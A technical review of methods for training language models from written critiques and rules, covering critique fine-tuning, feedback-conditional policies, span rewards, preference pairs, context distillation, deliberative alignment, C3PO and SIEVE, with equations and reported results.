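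CFT seems to depend heavily on detailed critiques. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that CFT can work well with such critiques, but they used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on short, general comments from GPT-5-nano, such as "Correct and clear; succinct and logically sound". The model's average score on five mathematics tests fell from 27.0 to 9.1 percent, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 63.8 to 27.0 percent.

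Comments like that could apply to almost any problem, so a model can learn to write them without learning any mathematics. It may also stop writing full solutions. RLTF-FM partly guards against this because it keeps training the answers with GRPO. But the CFT result comes from a rerun by researchers proposing a competing method, and it used feedback that CFT was not designed for. It shows that CFT is fragile, but doesn't fairly measure what CFT can do with good critiques.

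### Self-critique at test time

The RLTF-FM policy learns to predict critiques, so after training it can critique and revise its own answers without an outside feedback provider. Song and colleagues tested this for up to five rounds on Knights and Knaves and MATH500.

A comparison policy learned self-critique from rewards alone. It wrote a critique and then a revision, and the revision's reward determined whether the critique became more probable. On mathematics, this policy improved over rounds of self-critique about as much as one trained with GRPO without this self-critique training. Adding the loss for predicting the judge's critiques produced a significantly larger improvement, though the gains still levelled off after a few rounds.

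*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of self-correction with a teacher that was not a stronger model. The teacher can be the same model as the student, given privileged information such as the correct solution or unit test results. It is told to guide the student without revealing the answer. A text search and a model acting as judge checked the teacher's messages and flagged a revealed solution in 0.3 percent of cases on average.

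The student answers, receives a critique if the answer is wrong, and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of turns. Reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching a correct answer. To teach self-correction, the researchers also train it to predict the teacher's critiques without the privileged information the teacher has. The student therefore has to work out from its attempt alone what the teacher could see by comparing the attempt with the solution.

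Klissarov and colleagues report that training a model on dialogues with an informed teacher significantly improved its ability to correct itself, and that predicting the teacher's critiques was key to this result. At test time the model critiques and corrects its own answers, and it did better than a model that received critiques from the teacher. The researchers suggest that learning from an outside teacher prevents the repetitive loops that biased self-criticism can cause.

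The paper's main text gives no scores for this experiment, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. The experiment also doesn't show that first answers improved, and a user gets the benefit only by running additional rounds of criticism and revision. Training a student to predict critiques that depend on information it cannot see carries another risk. If the attempt does not show what is wrong, the student can at best guess a common fault, and it may learn to raise that objection against correct answers too.

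### Keeping a comment in the prompt

Hindsight methods treat a comment as a description of what an answer achieved. The idea comes from Hindsight Experience Replay, a 2017 method for training robots and other agents. If a robot arm misses its target, the method relabels the attempt as a success at reaching the place where the arm ended up. *Chain of Hindsight* (2023) applied this to language models by training them on answers together with comments on their quality. Developers then ask for a good answer by putting a favourable comment in the prompt. *Alignment with Textual Feedback* (ALT, 2024) extended the idea to fuller comments. Tayal and colleagues credit ALT with showing that models can learn how feedback relates to answers when the feedback stays in the prompt during training.

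Luo and colleagues put this approach on a firmer mathematical footing with their feedback-conditional policy (FCP). For each prompt x, a reference model writes an answer y, and a feedback provider writes a comment c on it. Supervised fine-tuning then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\big]$$

The method puts the comment before the prompt, between two markers. The comment describes the same answer that the policy learns to write, so the method doesn't need revised answers. It can train on a bad answer with the comment "incoherent and incomplete", because the example shows the policy what kind of answer gets that comment.

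With enough data, the best possible policy is a posterior distribution:

$$\pi(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;p(c\mid x,y)$$

Suppose the reference model writes `range(1, n + 1)` with probability 0.8 and `range(1, n)` with probability 0.2. The feedback provider wants n left out and calls the first version "correct" 10 percent of the time and the second 90 percent. Multiplying each version's probability by how often it is called "correct" gives 0.08 and 0.18. With "correct" in the prompt, the policy should write the second version 0.18 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 69 percent, of the time.

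The same posterior solves a reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is log p(c⁺ | x, y), the log-probability that the answer earns a favourable comment c⁺, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. Luo and colleagues use supervised fine-tuning instead because they can collect comments from a person or a model but usually cannot compute how probable each comment was. In the method's first stage, no comment can make the policy write an answer that the reference model never writes, because the posterior gives that answer zero probability.

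A second stage continues the training on new answers:

1. The researchers draw a favourable comment from a pool and put it in the prompt.
2. The policy writes answers that should earn this comment.
3. The feedback provider writes a new comment on each answer.
4. Fine-tuning pairs each answer with the comment it actually received.

If the policy's target is an "accurate and clear" answer but it makes a mistake, the answer gets a comment pointing out the mistake, and the policy learns to associate the answer with that criticism.

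### What disappears at test time

In the tests, no feedback provider comments on the policy's answer. The researchers instead fill the place for a comment with a favourable one drawn at random from the pool. A typical example is "Accurate and clear; concise and coherent reasoning; correct conclusion." It contains no information about the question, so it cannot help the model find a particular mistake. But the policy still receives a comment along with the prompt, whereas after RLTF-SD or SDPO it receives only the prompt. The scores therefore do not strictly measure unaided accuracy, although they require no outside help.

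The comment in the prompt strongly affects the policy's answers. On MATH500, the policy scored 68.5 percent with a fully positive comment, 61.1 percent with one that called the solution correct but verbose, and 17.1 percent with a fully negative one. A comment that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 22.7 to 74.3 percent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model without this training, scored between 76 and 78 percent whichever comment it received. The policy had learned what the comments mean, but it now writes much worse answers when its prompt contains the wrong one. Tayal and colleagues also warn that models trained on critiques in this way may follow them even when they are incorrect. Keeping a condition in the prompt may also help to keep conflicting critiques separate.

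### Comparison with scalar rewards

Luo and colleagues compared FCP with two methods that use scores. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trained only on correct answers, and GRPO used numerical ratings that GPT-5-nano gave along with its comments. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on five mathematics tests and three general reasoning tests.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
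| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| FCP, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| FCP, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The first stage did slightly worse than rejection sampling. The full method led the best score-based method by 0.3 points, which is too small to count as an advantage. Still, the result shows that a policy can learn about as much from comments as from ratings by the same judge. The experiment doesn't include the usual version of GRPO for mathematics, which gets its rewards by checking final answers.

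The claim that FCP needs no verifier, scores or filtering is also too strong for these experiments, which used scores to help select the data, though not in the loss. In the first stage, the researchers discarded prompts whose eight answers were all right or all wrong, then chose one correct and one incorrect answer for each remaining prompt. They also used GPT-5-nano's ratings to decide which comments were favourable enough for the pool.

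Later in training, GPT-5-nano rated FCP's answers lower than GRPO's, even though accuracy was similar. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that FCP is less prone to exploiting the judge's preferences. But FCP has its own weakness, because a favourable comment is not always a good one to condition on, even if it is accurate. When the pool included praise for conciseness, the policy wrote shorter answers, received more praise for brevity and trained on those answers, and the loss became unstable. After the researchers removed comments about length, the answers grew steadily longer, as they did under GRPO.

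### Turning a critique into rewards for spans

Scores can also preserve some of a critique's content if they apply to parts of an answer. Suppose the policy is given the ILF study's task of adding up the three lowest positive numbers in a list, and it writes `return sum(sorted(nums)[:3])`. A critique might read, "Sorting first is right, but zeros and negative numbers should not count."

*Text2Grad*, a 2025 paper that the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted for 2026, matches phrases in the critique to spans, or stretches of text, in the answer. In this example, `sorted` could get a reward of +1 and `nums` a reward of −1, while the other tokens get 0. If δ is the reward of each token, a simple version of the update is

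$$g=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

This makes sorting more likely and the unfiltered list less likely. A reward model learns from annotated examples to write critiques and assign such rewards, so training can continue on new answers without a person commenting on each one.

The conversion works best when the critique objects to something in the output. Here the mistake is a missing filter, which no token in the program represents. An annotator could blame `nums`, the slice `[:3]` or the whole line, and each choice would change the policy differently. Even with the right span, a penalty only makes `nums` less likely and does not teach the policy to write `n for n in nums if n > 0` instead. SDPO can teach the replacement to some extent, because it also adjusts the probabilities of tokens that the policy did not write.

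Song and colleagues object that span rewards reduce the critique to much the same kind of numerical signal as ordinary reinforcement learning uses. The numbers do leave out the reason for a correction, but they keep its location, which can still be valuable. Tayal and colleagues cite studies in which rewards for individual reasoning steps worked substantially better than rewards for final answers. Annotators in those studies judged each step directly, so the results are evidence that locating mistakes helps, but they don't show how reliably a program can extract locations from critiques.

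### Training on pairs of first and revised answers

A critique can also supply a preference pair, with the revised answer y₁ preferred to the first answer y₀. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method, trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss compares the policy with a fixed reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

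where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Both probabilities use the original prompt, so the critique is absent from the loss.

Unlike ILF, this method keeps the first answer and trains the policy away from it. The revised program might be `return sum(sorted(n for n in nums if n > 0)[:3])`. Both programs begin with `return sum(sorted(`, so the terms for these tokens cancel and the update concentrates on the repair and the tokens after it.

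The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other, so it can fall even when the policy becomes less likely to write the revised answer. For example, if training multiplies the probability of the revised answer by 0.37 and that of the first answer by 0.05, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13 with β at 1. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for the revised answer is one way to counteract the drop in its probability.

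Preference pairs built from revisions also depend on the critique being right. The revision is labeled as the preferred answer unless a test or a judge checks it, so a mistaken critique can cause the worse answer to be preferred. The policy can also learn accidental differences between the two answers, such as greater length or an opening apology, if these features occur mainly in the preferred answers.

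For the critique about zeros and negative numbers, the methods retain the following information:

| Training signal | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The critique as text to predict | The full wording, including the praise | A direct effect on the choice of answer |
| The first program, with the critique as a condition | The wording and the program it describes | The repaired program |
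| Rewards for spans | Which parts the critique praised or blamed | The reason, and what to write instead |
| The first and revised programs as a pair | The mistake and its repair | The reason, and the praise for sorting |
| One score for the program | Whether it was good enough | The location, the reason and the repair |

The pair doesn't convey the critique's praise for sorting, because both programs sort the list. It also doesn't show whether the revised program is better because it excludes zeros, excludes negative numbers, or filters a list before using it. A policy that learns the last of these might start filtering lists in tasks where every number should count. One sentence of the critique rules out that explanation, but a policy trained only on pairs would need other pairs to learn when to filter.

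## Turning a missing constraint into a standing rule

A developer can produce more training examples from a single critique if it contains a requirement that also applies to other answers. A language model restates the requirement as a rule, writes prompts to which the rule applies, and answers them with the rule in its context. The developer then trains the policy on those prompts and answers, leaving out the rule.

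Suppose a user asks for the average speed of a car that covers 150 kilometres in two hours. The policy answers "75", and the critique is "You left out the units." In this invented example, the procedure would run as follows:

1. A model restates the critique: "When an answer is a physical quantity, give its unit."
2. It writes new prompts to which the rule applies. One asks for the volume of a tank that measures 2 by 3 by 1.5 metres, and another asks how much energy a 60-watt bulb uses in five hours.
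3. The policy answers with the rule in its prompt: "9 cubic metres" and "300 watt-hours".
4. The developer deletes the rule and trains the policy to give these answers to the bare prompts.

ILF would get one training pair from this critique, the car question with the answer "75 km/h". The rule can produce thousands of pairs on subjects the user never raised. But the critique doesn't cover cases where units are unwanted. Someone who asks for x in 3x = 225, or for a bare number to paste into a spreadsheet, wants "75", and none of the new pairs would teach the policy to answer without a unit.

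The restatement in step 1 seems to matter. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems and write general lessons from its own solutions. With neither in its prompt, the model solved 75.1 percent of the validation problems. Adding the raw solutions lowered accuracy to 70.5 percent, while adding the lessons raised it to 77.4 percent. The model wrote these lessons without knowing whether its solutions were correct, so they are weaker guidance than an informed critique.

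### Context distillation

Steps 3 and 4 are an example of context distillation, the technique that Constitutional AI's supervised phase resembles. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the technique in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), and Snell, Klein and Zhong developed it in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022). If z is the text to remove and π₀ is the model before training, the simplest version minimizes

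$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The model writes y from x and z, and the policy learns to write y from x alone. In a second version, the policy learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token rather than a single sampled answer. The two losses have the same gradient on average because they differ only by the teacher's entropy, which does not depend on θ.

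This is close to self-distillation with critiques, except that z isn't about any particular answer, so it doesn't go out of date as the policy changes.

Ye and colleagues make the procedure on-policy much as SDPO does, but they put z in the teacher's prompt instead of feedback and freeze the teacher's weights. They tested this method, OPCD, on two system prompts (instructions a developer places before a conversation), one for multiple-choice medical questions and one for classifying harmful text. The last two columns of the table give accuracy after training, with the system prompt removed.

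| Task and model | Untrained, no prompt | Untrained, with prompt | Earlier context distillation | OPCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
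| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

Most of the differences between OPCD and the earlier method are small for tests of about 500 questions, where each score has a standard error of around two points, but OPCD did better in five of six cases.

In every row, both methods also beat the untrained model with the prompt in its context. A policy that had only absorbed the prompt should have matched that model, not beaten it. Ye and colleagues point out that, for similar results in mathematics and games, the student also learns from the extra problems it sees during training. It may also have learned to answer in the expected format. The comparison doesn't include a run distilled from a teacher with an irrelevant prompt, which would show how much of the gain comes from the instructions themselves.

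Context distillation can also change behaviour unrelated to the context. When a three-billion-parameter Qwen model learned the safety prompt from a larger teacher, OPCD roughly preserved its accuracy on the medical questions. Accuracy ended about four points lower with the earlier method, which trains on the teacher's text.

### When the rule returns to the prompt

A user may repeat a rule that the policy has already learned, and developers may leave an old system prompt in place. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *When Context Returns*, using on-policy distillation in 14 combinations of models and tasks, including the medical and safety prompts, two text games and mathematics. In eight of them, putting the text back after training lowered the model's accuracy and often turned correct answers into wrong ones.

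The cause they propose is that the loss constrains only π(· | x), the behaviour without the text. The same weights also determine π(· | x, z), and nothing in the loss keeps that behaviour stable while the weights change. Their remedy adds a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}+\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)]\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)\big)$$

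Because of the stop-gradient, sg, the new term pulls the behaviour with the text towards the behaviour without it, not the other way round. The term requires one extra scoring pass per step.

A small value of this term limits how much accuracy can fall when the text is put back. By Pinsker's inequality, the chance of a correct answer can change by at most √(KL/2) on average, where KL is the average divergence over whole answers. If KL is 0.02, the average change is at most 10 percentage points.

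Wang and colleagues measure harm by taking the questions the policy answers correctly without the text and finding the share it gets wrong with the text. The extra term reduced this share in 12 of the 14 combinations, by 7.2 points on average. The share also includes errors from ordinary variation between two attempts at the same question, so it would be above zero even if the text had no effect.

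### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (December 2024) likewise removes safety rules from the prompts used to fine-tune models that reason at length before they answer. For each training prompt, the developers give the model the relevant parts of a written safety specification, and the model reasons about them and answers. A second model, which is also given the specification, filters the results. The developers then delete the specification from the prompt and fine-tune on the reasoning and the answer. During later reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the specification scores the answers.

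Unlike ordinary context distillation, deliberative alignment intentionally keeps traces of the deleted text. The reasoning is supposed to mention the specification so that the policy learns to recall the rule and decide whether it applies, whereas a revised answer in ILF should not mention the critique. For the car question, the target would include a remark that the answer is a speed and therefore needs a unit. For 3x = 225, the model could reason that x is a pure number.

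### Rules that apply only sometimes

Most work on context distillation has dealt with rules that always hold. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied rules with a limited scope, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." If S is the set of prompts to which rule z applies, the ideal policy is

$$\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)=\begin{cases}\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,z) & \text{if } x\in S\\[2pt] \pi_0(\cdot\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

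Ordinary context distillation trains only on the first line, so its loss doesn't penalize the policy for dropping emojis everywhere.

Adding prompts outside S can solve this only if their answers come from the model without the rule. Stephan and colleagues' results suggest that a teacher given the rule often applies it to unrelated prompts. Even when they told the model to apply the feedback only where relevant, its answers to other prompts changed considerably, and distillation would train the student to make the same mistake.

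Their method, C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization), therefore builds three sets of prompts for each rule. One of their rules asks for nothing but a code snippet in reply to specific Python coding questions. For this rule, the sets include the following:

- In scope: "Write a basic Queue class in Python."
- Near scope: "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?"
- Out of scope: "When did the Haitian revolution begin?"

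GPT-4 first lists categories of prompts where the rule could matter, then writes in-scope and near-scope prompts for each category. The near-scope prompts resemble in-scope prompts in wording or subject but should not trigger the rule. The out-of-scope prompts come from an existing dataset.

The original model answers every prompt without the rule. For in-scope prompts, it also revises its answer to follow the rule, which gives a pair with the revision y⁺ preferred to the first answer y⁻. The loss is

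$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C3PO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in scope})+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{out of scope})+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near scope})$$

The first term trains on the preference pairs. The other two are supervised fine-tuning losses on the original model's own answers, which keep behaviour roughly constant where the rule is irrelevant.

Because the preferred answer always comes from one known source and the rejected answer from another, Stephan and colleagues can work out what the preference term aims at. Let π⁺ be the distribution of revised answers and π⁻ that of first answers. The ideal policy is then

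$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi^-(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y\mid x)}{\pi^-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where β is DPO's constant. Suppose first answers to questions about physical quantities include the unit 20 percent of the time and revised answers 90 percent. With β at 1, the ideal policy includes the unit 90 percent of the time, the same target as context distillation on the revisions. With β at 2, the figure is 60 percent, and with β at 0.5 it is 99.7 percent. A small β can therefore make the policy follow the rule more consistently than the model that had the rule in its prompt.

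### How much compliance C3PO gives up

The experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct and 100 rules, half written by the researchers and half by GPT-4. Each score compares the adapted and original models' answers to the same prompt. For 14 rules that a program can check, such as limits on length, the score is 1 if only the adapted model's answer follows the rule, −1 if only the original's does, and 0 otherwise. For the other rules, GPT-4 compares the two answers on a scale from −1 to 1.

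The compliance score is the average over in-scope prompts. The overgeneralization score is the average of the absolute values over near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel out. The combined score is the average of compliance and one minus overgeneralization.

| Method | Compliance | Overgeneralization | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
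| Rule in the prompt, with reasoning about its relevance | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Context distillation | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Context distillation plus unrelated prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

Compared with leaving the rule in the prompt, C3PO cut overgeneralization by 70 percent but also cut compliance by 17 percent. This tradeoff is good for most purposes, though perhaps not for a safety rule, where failing to apply the rule may do far more harm than applying it needlessly. The combined score weights the two errors equally.

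The method in the fourth row is the most useful comparison because, like C3PO, it trains on the original model's answers to unrelated prompts. C3PO's compliance was 0.20 higher, and its overgeneralization was only slightly worse. The advantage therefore comes from training on preference pairs instead of imitating the revisions. But training on the pairs alone gave the worst combined result, with low compliance even on in-scope prompts. The training terms that preserve behaviour elsewhere apparently also kept the policy's answers usable where the rule applied.

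Asking the model to reason about relevance first halved overgeneralization, but it made the model too cautious and cut compliance by two-fifths. This is not strong evidence against deliberative alignment, which trains the model to do this reasoning and uses much more capable models. Newer models may also judge a rule's scope better from the prompt alone, which would shrink C3PO's lead over prompting.

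Holding behaviour constant too strictly can also reduce compliance with the rule. Compliance fell substantially when Stephan and colleagues made the policy match the original model's full probabilities on unrelated prompts, and not just its sampled answers. They suspect that the policy can't learn the rule without changing subtly outside the rule's scope.

GPT-4's comparisons would probably show some apparent overgeneralization even without training, because two answers from an unchanged model would rarely follow a rule to exactly the same degree. Scoring fresh answers from the original model would have measured this baseline. The scores also reflect only changes related to the rule, so a model that became worse at arithmetic after learning a rule about emojis would not score lower.

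GPT-4's judgement of scope is a larger problem. GPT-4 decided which prompts each rule covered and scored most of the answers, and the test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, so a policy could follow GPT-4's misreading of a rule and still score well. All 100 rules were also written to apply only in certain contexts, but users seldom specify the context when they critique a single answer. For example, if a user wrote "You left out the units", GPT-4 would have to guess whether the user also objects to "3 eggs" in a recipe. Asking the user whether the critique applies to a few near-scope prompts would often resolve this, but C3PO has no such step.

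### Learning from a few instructions

A critic may give only a handful of instructions and no example answers. A NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, *Sample-Efficient Parametric Learning from Natural Language*, studied the simplest form of context distillation (fine-tuning on sampled answers) with very little data. On factual and stylistic tasks, this method could outperform both standard fine-tuning and keeping the feedback in the prompt. In preliminary tests, however, the model had trouble when feedback accumulated and got worse at following earlier rules, a difficulty that grows with the number of critiques.

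Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026), in *SIEVE*, add a way to handle scope when there are many rules. Their main test uses 30 discount rules for a shop, for instance that students get 15 percent off books. The model has to calculate the price of a shopping cart without seeing the rules. The developers supply the rules and three example questions, and the method does the rest:

1. A model splits the text into separate rules.
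2. A base model, one trained only to predict text, picks a set of rules that might apply together. Models trained to follow instructions kept choosing almost the same sets.
3. Another model writes a question to which these rules should apply.
4. It then checks all 30 rules and keeps those needed to answer the question.
5. The teacher answers with only the needed rules in view, and the student learns to match its probabilities with no rules in view.

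"Three examples" refers to the human effort, since training used up to 16,000 generated questions. Context distillation on the three questions alone reached 3 percent accuracy with Qwen3-8B. With 8,000 generated questions and all 30 rules in the teacher's prompt, it reached 30 percent, and showing the teacher only the needed rules raised this to 36 percent. The advantage persisted when the competing method trained on questions from the program that generated the test, scoring 27 percent against SIEVE's 34 percent with the same number of training questions. Gaps of six or seven points are not decisive on 256 test questions, but both comparisons suggest that irrelevant rules cause the teacher to make mistakes, which the student then learns.

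Only the exact price counts as correct, so applying a discount to the wrong cart lowers accuracy. The test therefore measures whether the model applies discounts only to the right carts within the shop, but no test measures whether it now gives students cheaper books in questions that never mention these discounts. The rules also include the conditions under which they apply, so the checking step involves much less guesswork than it would with a complaint that left them out.

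SIEVE's success depended on how well the model could apply the rules when they were in its prompt. Qwen3-8B did better after training than with all the rules in its prompt. So did Rnj-1, another eight-billion-parameter model, which scored 17.0 percent after training and 14.0 percent with the rules. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 4.5 percent with the rules and 3.4 percent after training. It could not apply the rules reliably even with them in its prompt, so its answers gave the student little to learn from.

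A few comments can also train the judge instead of the policy. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) uses expert comments on a small number of answers to build a proxy reward, a model that judges answers in the experts' place. The policy trains against the proxy until it starts to exploit the proxy's errors. The experts then comment on new answers to update the proxy. With fine-tuned proxies, Qwen3-8B recovered 80 percent of the performance with up to 20 times fewer expert samples and all of it with 3 times fewer, while Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 recovered all of it with 10 times fewer. This approach doesn't require anyone to write down a rule or its scope, but the experts have to keep correcting the proxy as the policy changes.

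## How the content of a critique changes what is learned

Most comparisons of these methods give each one the same feedback. A few studies fix the method and vary the feedback, which shows more directly what the policy learns from a critique.

Song and colleagues tested the simplest change, which is to keep only the verdict. In place of the judge's critique, they gave the policy one sentence on whether its previous answer was correct. They tried this with both RLTF-SD and multi-turn GRPO, on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500 after training on DAPO.

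Full critiques gave better results in nearly every comparison, for both first and revised answers. The exception was first-answer accuracy on Knights and Knaves with multi-turn GRPO, where they made little difference. Song and colleagues explain that without distillation, neither kind of feedback can change first answers much. This can't be the whole explanation, because full critiques apparently did help multi-turn GRPO on MATH500.

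A bare verdict taught the policy little about these puzzles, which isn't surprising because there are 32 ways to divide five people into liars and truth-tellers, and "incorrect" rules out only one. But removing the judge's text also removed any answers it contained, and two of the judge's three published critiques included the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the text mattered, but not whether the policy learned from the location of the mistake, the explanation or the answer.

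### Critiques that follow the model's own steps

In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared critiques with worked solutions. They trained the solver, Qwen3-1.7B, with a recipe close to OPSD's. In one run, the self-teacher's prompt contained the dataset's reference solution. In another, it contained a critique by QwQ-32B, a larger, frozen model. A third run used GRPO, with neither a solution nor a critique.

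The critic received the problem, the reference solution and the solver's attempt. Its instructions distinguished four cases:

- If the attempt was correct, the critic copied it.
- If the answer was correct but an important step lacked a justification, the critic copied the attempt and added the justification.
- If the solver had run out of space, the critic condensed the work and finished the solution.
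- If the answer was wrong, the critic copied the steps before the first mistake, replaced the wrong step without quoting it, and continued to the final answer in the solver's own notation.

Kara and Ersoy selected problems that the solver got right in fewer than 5 of 16 attempts and that the critic could solve. This left 312 problems, 282 for training and 30 for testing. The solver answered each test problem 12 times without a critique.

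| Training signal | Average accuracy | Majority answer correct | At least one of 12 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Step-aligned critique | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Critiques beat reference solutions by 5.3 points in average accuracy, or 19 more correct answers out of 360. The leads in the other two columns are four problems and one problem. Kara and Ersoy also saved the solver every ten steps and, for each measure, reported the result from whichever save scored best on the test problems. The solver trained on critiques led GRPO by 16.1 points at its best, but self-distillation's lead was only about 8 points by the end of training.

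In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation for mathematics, Robert and Qader (2026) warn that scores on a 30-question test can differ by up to 15 points between two random seeds. Averaging 12 answers per problem reduces that noise, but 30 problems are still a small sample. Robert and Qader also point out that even random training signals have raised the scores of Qwen models, and this experiment had no run with irrelevant text in the self-teacher's prompt.

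The comparison with GRPO has another weakness. As in OPSD, only the self-teacher ran in thinking mode, which gave the solver something extra to imitate that GRPO did not provide. Both self-distillation runs had this advantage, so the comparison between critiques and reference solutions is fairer.

When an attempt is wrong, these critiques point out the mistake and also give the rest of the derivation and the final answer. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of worked solution, one adapted to the solver's attempt and one written independently of it. Kara and Ersoy did not test critiques that name the wrong step and leave the correction to the solver.

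### Why a correct solution can penalize correct steps

They explain the difference by the advantage, or score, that SDPO gives each token. The score is negative whenever the privileged text makes a token less probable, even if the token is correct. Suppose a solver correctly begins "Let x be the width" and gives the token `x` a probability of 0.7. If the reference solution calls the width w, it might lower that probability to 0.2, for a score of ln(0.2/0.7) = −1.25. A critique that repeats the correct step might instead raise the probability to 0.95, for a score of 0.31.

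Later the solver writes that 7 × 8 is 54. If either text lowers the probability of `54` from 0.3 to 0.01, that token's score is −3.40. But if the reference solution also lowers the scores of 200 correct tokens by 0.1 each because its wording differs, their total of −20 outweighs the score for the mistake.

In the attempts Kara and Ersoy plotted, scores with a reference solution were negative across almost the whole attempt, even when the attempt was correct. With a step-aligned critique, scores were positive for correct steps and sharply negative around the mistake. When the solver had started badly and run out of space, the critic wrote a complete solution, and the scores resembled those from a reference solution. The plots illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how common it is. They trained with the teacher as the first argument of the divergence, so these scores only approximate the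 actual updates.

The wording of a critique can matter even when its judgement is right. Kara and Ersoy describe two kinds of accurate critique that gave misleading scores:

- **"This step is correct", without the step itself.** The self-teacher had no copy of the solver's wording to follow, so it preferred other phrasings and gave the correct steps negative scores.
- **The wrong step in full, followed by a correction.** The self-teacher tended to copy the quoted mistake, so the wrong tokens got positive scores.

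Kara and Ersoy suspect that both problems come from induction heads, parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict whatever followed it. Copying would also explain why SDPO worked worse when the self-teacher's prompt included the original answer. Their remedy is to copy only the correct part. They base this on plots of individual attempts and did not train a separate solver on each kind of critique.

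A critique may not need to copy anything if there are few ways to write the answer. Gensyn's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, a blog post about the same study, includes a short Python program that mistakenly uses `=` for a comparison, in `i % 3 = 0`. The critique gives the line number and suggests `==` without repeating any of the correct code, yet the largest changes in probability are around the mistake. This brief critique may have been enough because code leaves less room for rephrasing than a mathematical argument.

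### How worked solutions suppress doubt

Reference solutions can also change how a policy reasons. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that self-distillation made models express less doubt and become less accurate on unfamiliar mathematics. Their experiments used reference solutions, not critiques.

The researchers first measured how privileged information affects a model before any training. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, 100 problems that it could sometimes solve. They then counted how often the model used ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

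| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct solution's final write-up, without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter answers contain fewer doubt words, but the rate of doubt words also fell, from about 14 per thousand tokens without help to about 5 with the full solution.

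Kim and colleagues attribute the change to how much the added text c reveals about an ideal answer y*:

$$I(y^*;c\mid x)=H(y^*\mid x)-H(y^*\mid x,c)$$

where H is entropy. The full solution reveals the most, because the other two texts are derived from it. But that reasoning doesn't establish which of the other two reveals more, so the order of the middle rows is an assumption. The write-up in the second row normally states the final answer, yet it barely reduced the model's doubt. Having a line of reasoning to follow seems to matter more than knowing the answer.

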